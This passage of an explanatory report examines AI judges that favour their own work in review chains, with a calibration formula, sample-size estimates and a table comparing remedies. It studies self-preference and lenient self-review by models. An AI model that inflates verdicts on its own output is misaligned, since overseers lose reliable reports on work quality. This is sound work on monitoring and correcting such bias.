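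share of good work = (share approved − miss rate) / (1 − wrong rejection rate − miss rate)

Suppose a model approves 82% of its own work. On a labeled sample, it misses 30% of its own faults and wrongly rejects 5% of its good work. The formula gives (0.82 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.30), so 80% of the work is good. If the developer had instead used a 20% miss rate measured on another model's work, the formula would give about 83%. The developer therefore needs to measure the error rates on the same combination of judge and author as the approval rate.

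This correction can fix a benchmark score, but it doesn't identify which approved pieces are faulty. In a review chain, calibration is more useful for choosing a reviewer, setting an approval threshold or deciding how many approved pieces people should recheck.

Measuring the miss rate can take many labels. If 20% of the work is faulty, 200 labeled pieces include only about 40 faulty ones. A measured miss rate of 30% would then have a 95% interval of roughly 16% to 44%, too wide to distinguish a lenient judge from one that misses 20%. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way takes about 320 faulty pieces, or 1,600 labeled pieces in total. Tests can supply many of the labels for code, but people have to label most open-ended work.

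Lagonsin reports that Google's October 2026 guidance recommends two checks that help with calibration: giving a judge the same work several times to see whether its scores vary, and comparing its verdicts with those of human experts. Repetition can reveal an unclear rubric, but it can't detect self-preference, because a judge that always gives its own work an extra point still scores consistently.

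Google recommends correcting for chance agreement when comparing a judge with people, as Norman and colleagues did. If 80% of the work is good, a judge that approves everything agrees with the correct verdict 80% of the time while catching no faults, but its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is zero. Even a high kappa can hide self-preference if the sample mixes work by many authors, so a developer should also calculate the miss rate for each author.

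Google also suggests having at least two models judge the same work and watching for disagreement. This can reveal when one judge has changed or become less reliable, but it won't catch a mistake that the models share.

Chen, Wei and colleagues recommend checking how well a model performs a task before using it as a judge, and sending each kind of work to the model that is best at it. In their tests, models that performed better were usually better judges. But in a review chain, the best model for the task may be the one that did the work, so following this advice can increase self-review unless the developer also excludes that model from reviewing its own work.

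### Comparing the remedies

No study appears to have tested all of these remedies on the same judges and tasks, so the table compares what each one addresses and its drawbacks, but does not rank them by effect size.

| Remedy | Main cost | Leniency toward own work | Shared errors | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run by a program | Writing good tests | Removes it where tests decide | Removes them where tests decide | Strong for checkable criteria |
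| Panel of different families | One run per judge | Limits one member's influence | Helps only when members make different mistakes | Lower ratios on code, less clear on IFEval |
| Separate choice for each quality | Longer verdicts | May reduce the effect of style | Little reason to expect help | One study of four judges, with most of the gain in one |
| Hidden author | Almost none | Removes the effect of names and labels | No direct effect | Label effects vary widely by task and model |
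| New conversation | Processing the material again | Reduces leniency toward an earlier turn | Little reason to expect help | Clear improvement on code |
| Reasoning first | More computation | Inconsistent | Can help if the judge reworks the problem | Fewer errors on math, mixed results for favoritism |
| Activation steering | Access to the model's internals | Can target it directly | Little reason to expect help | Early research |
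| Adjustment toward a consensus | Many judges during training | Reduces differences between judges | May reinforce them | One study of ten judges |
| Calibration with tests or human labels | Hundreds or thousands of verdicts | Corrects overall scores | Corrects overall scores if the labels are independent | Sound arithmetic, but few direct tests on self-preference |
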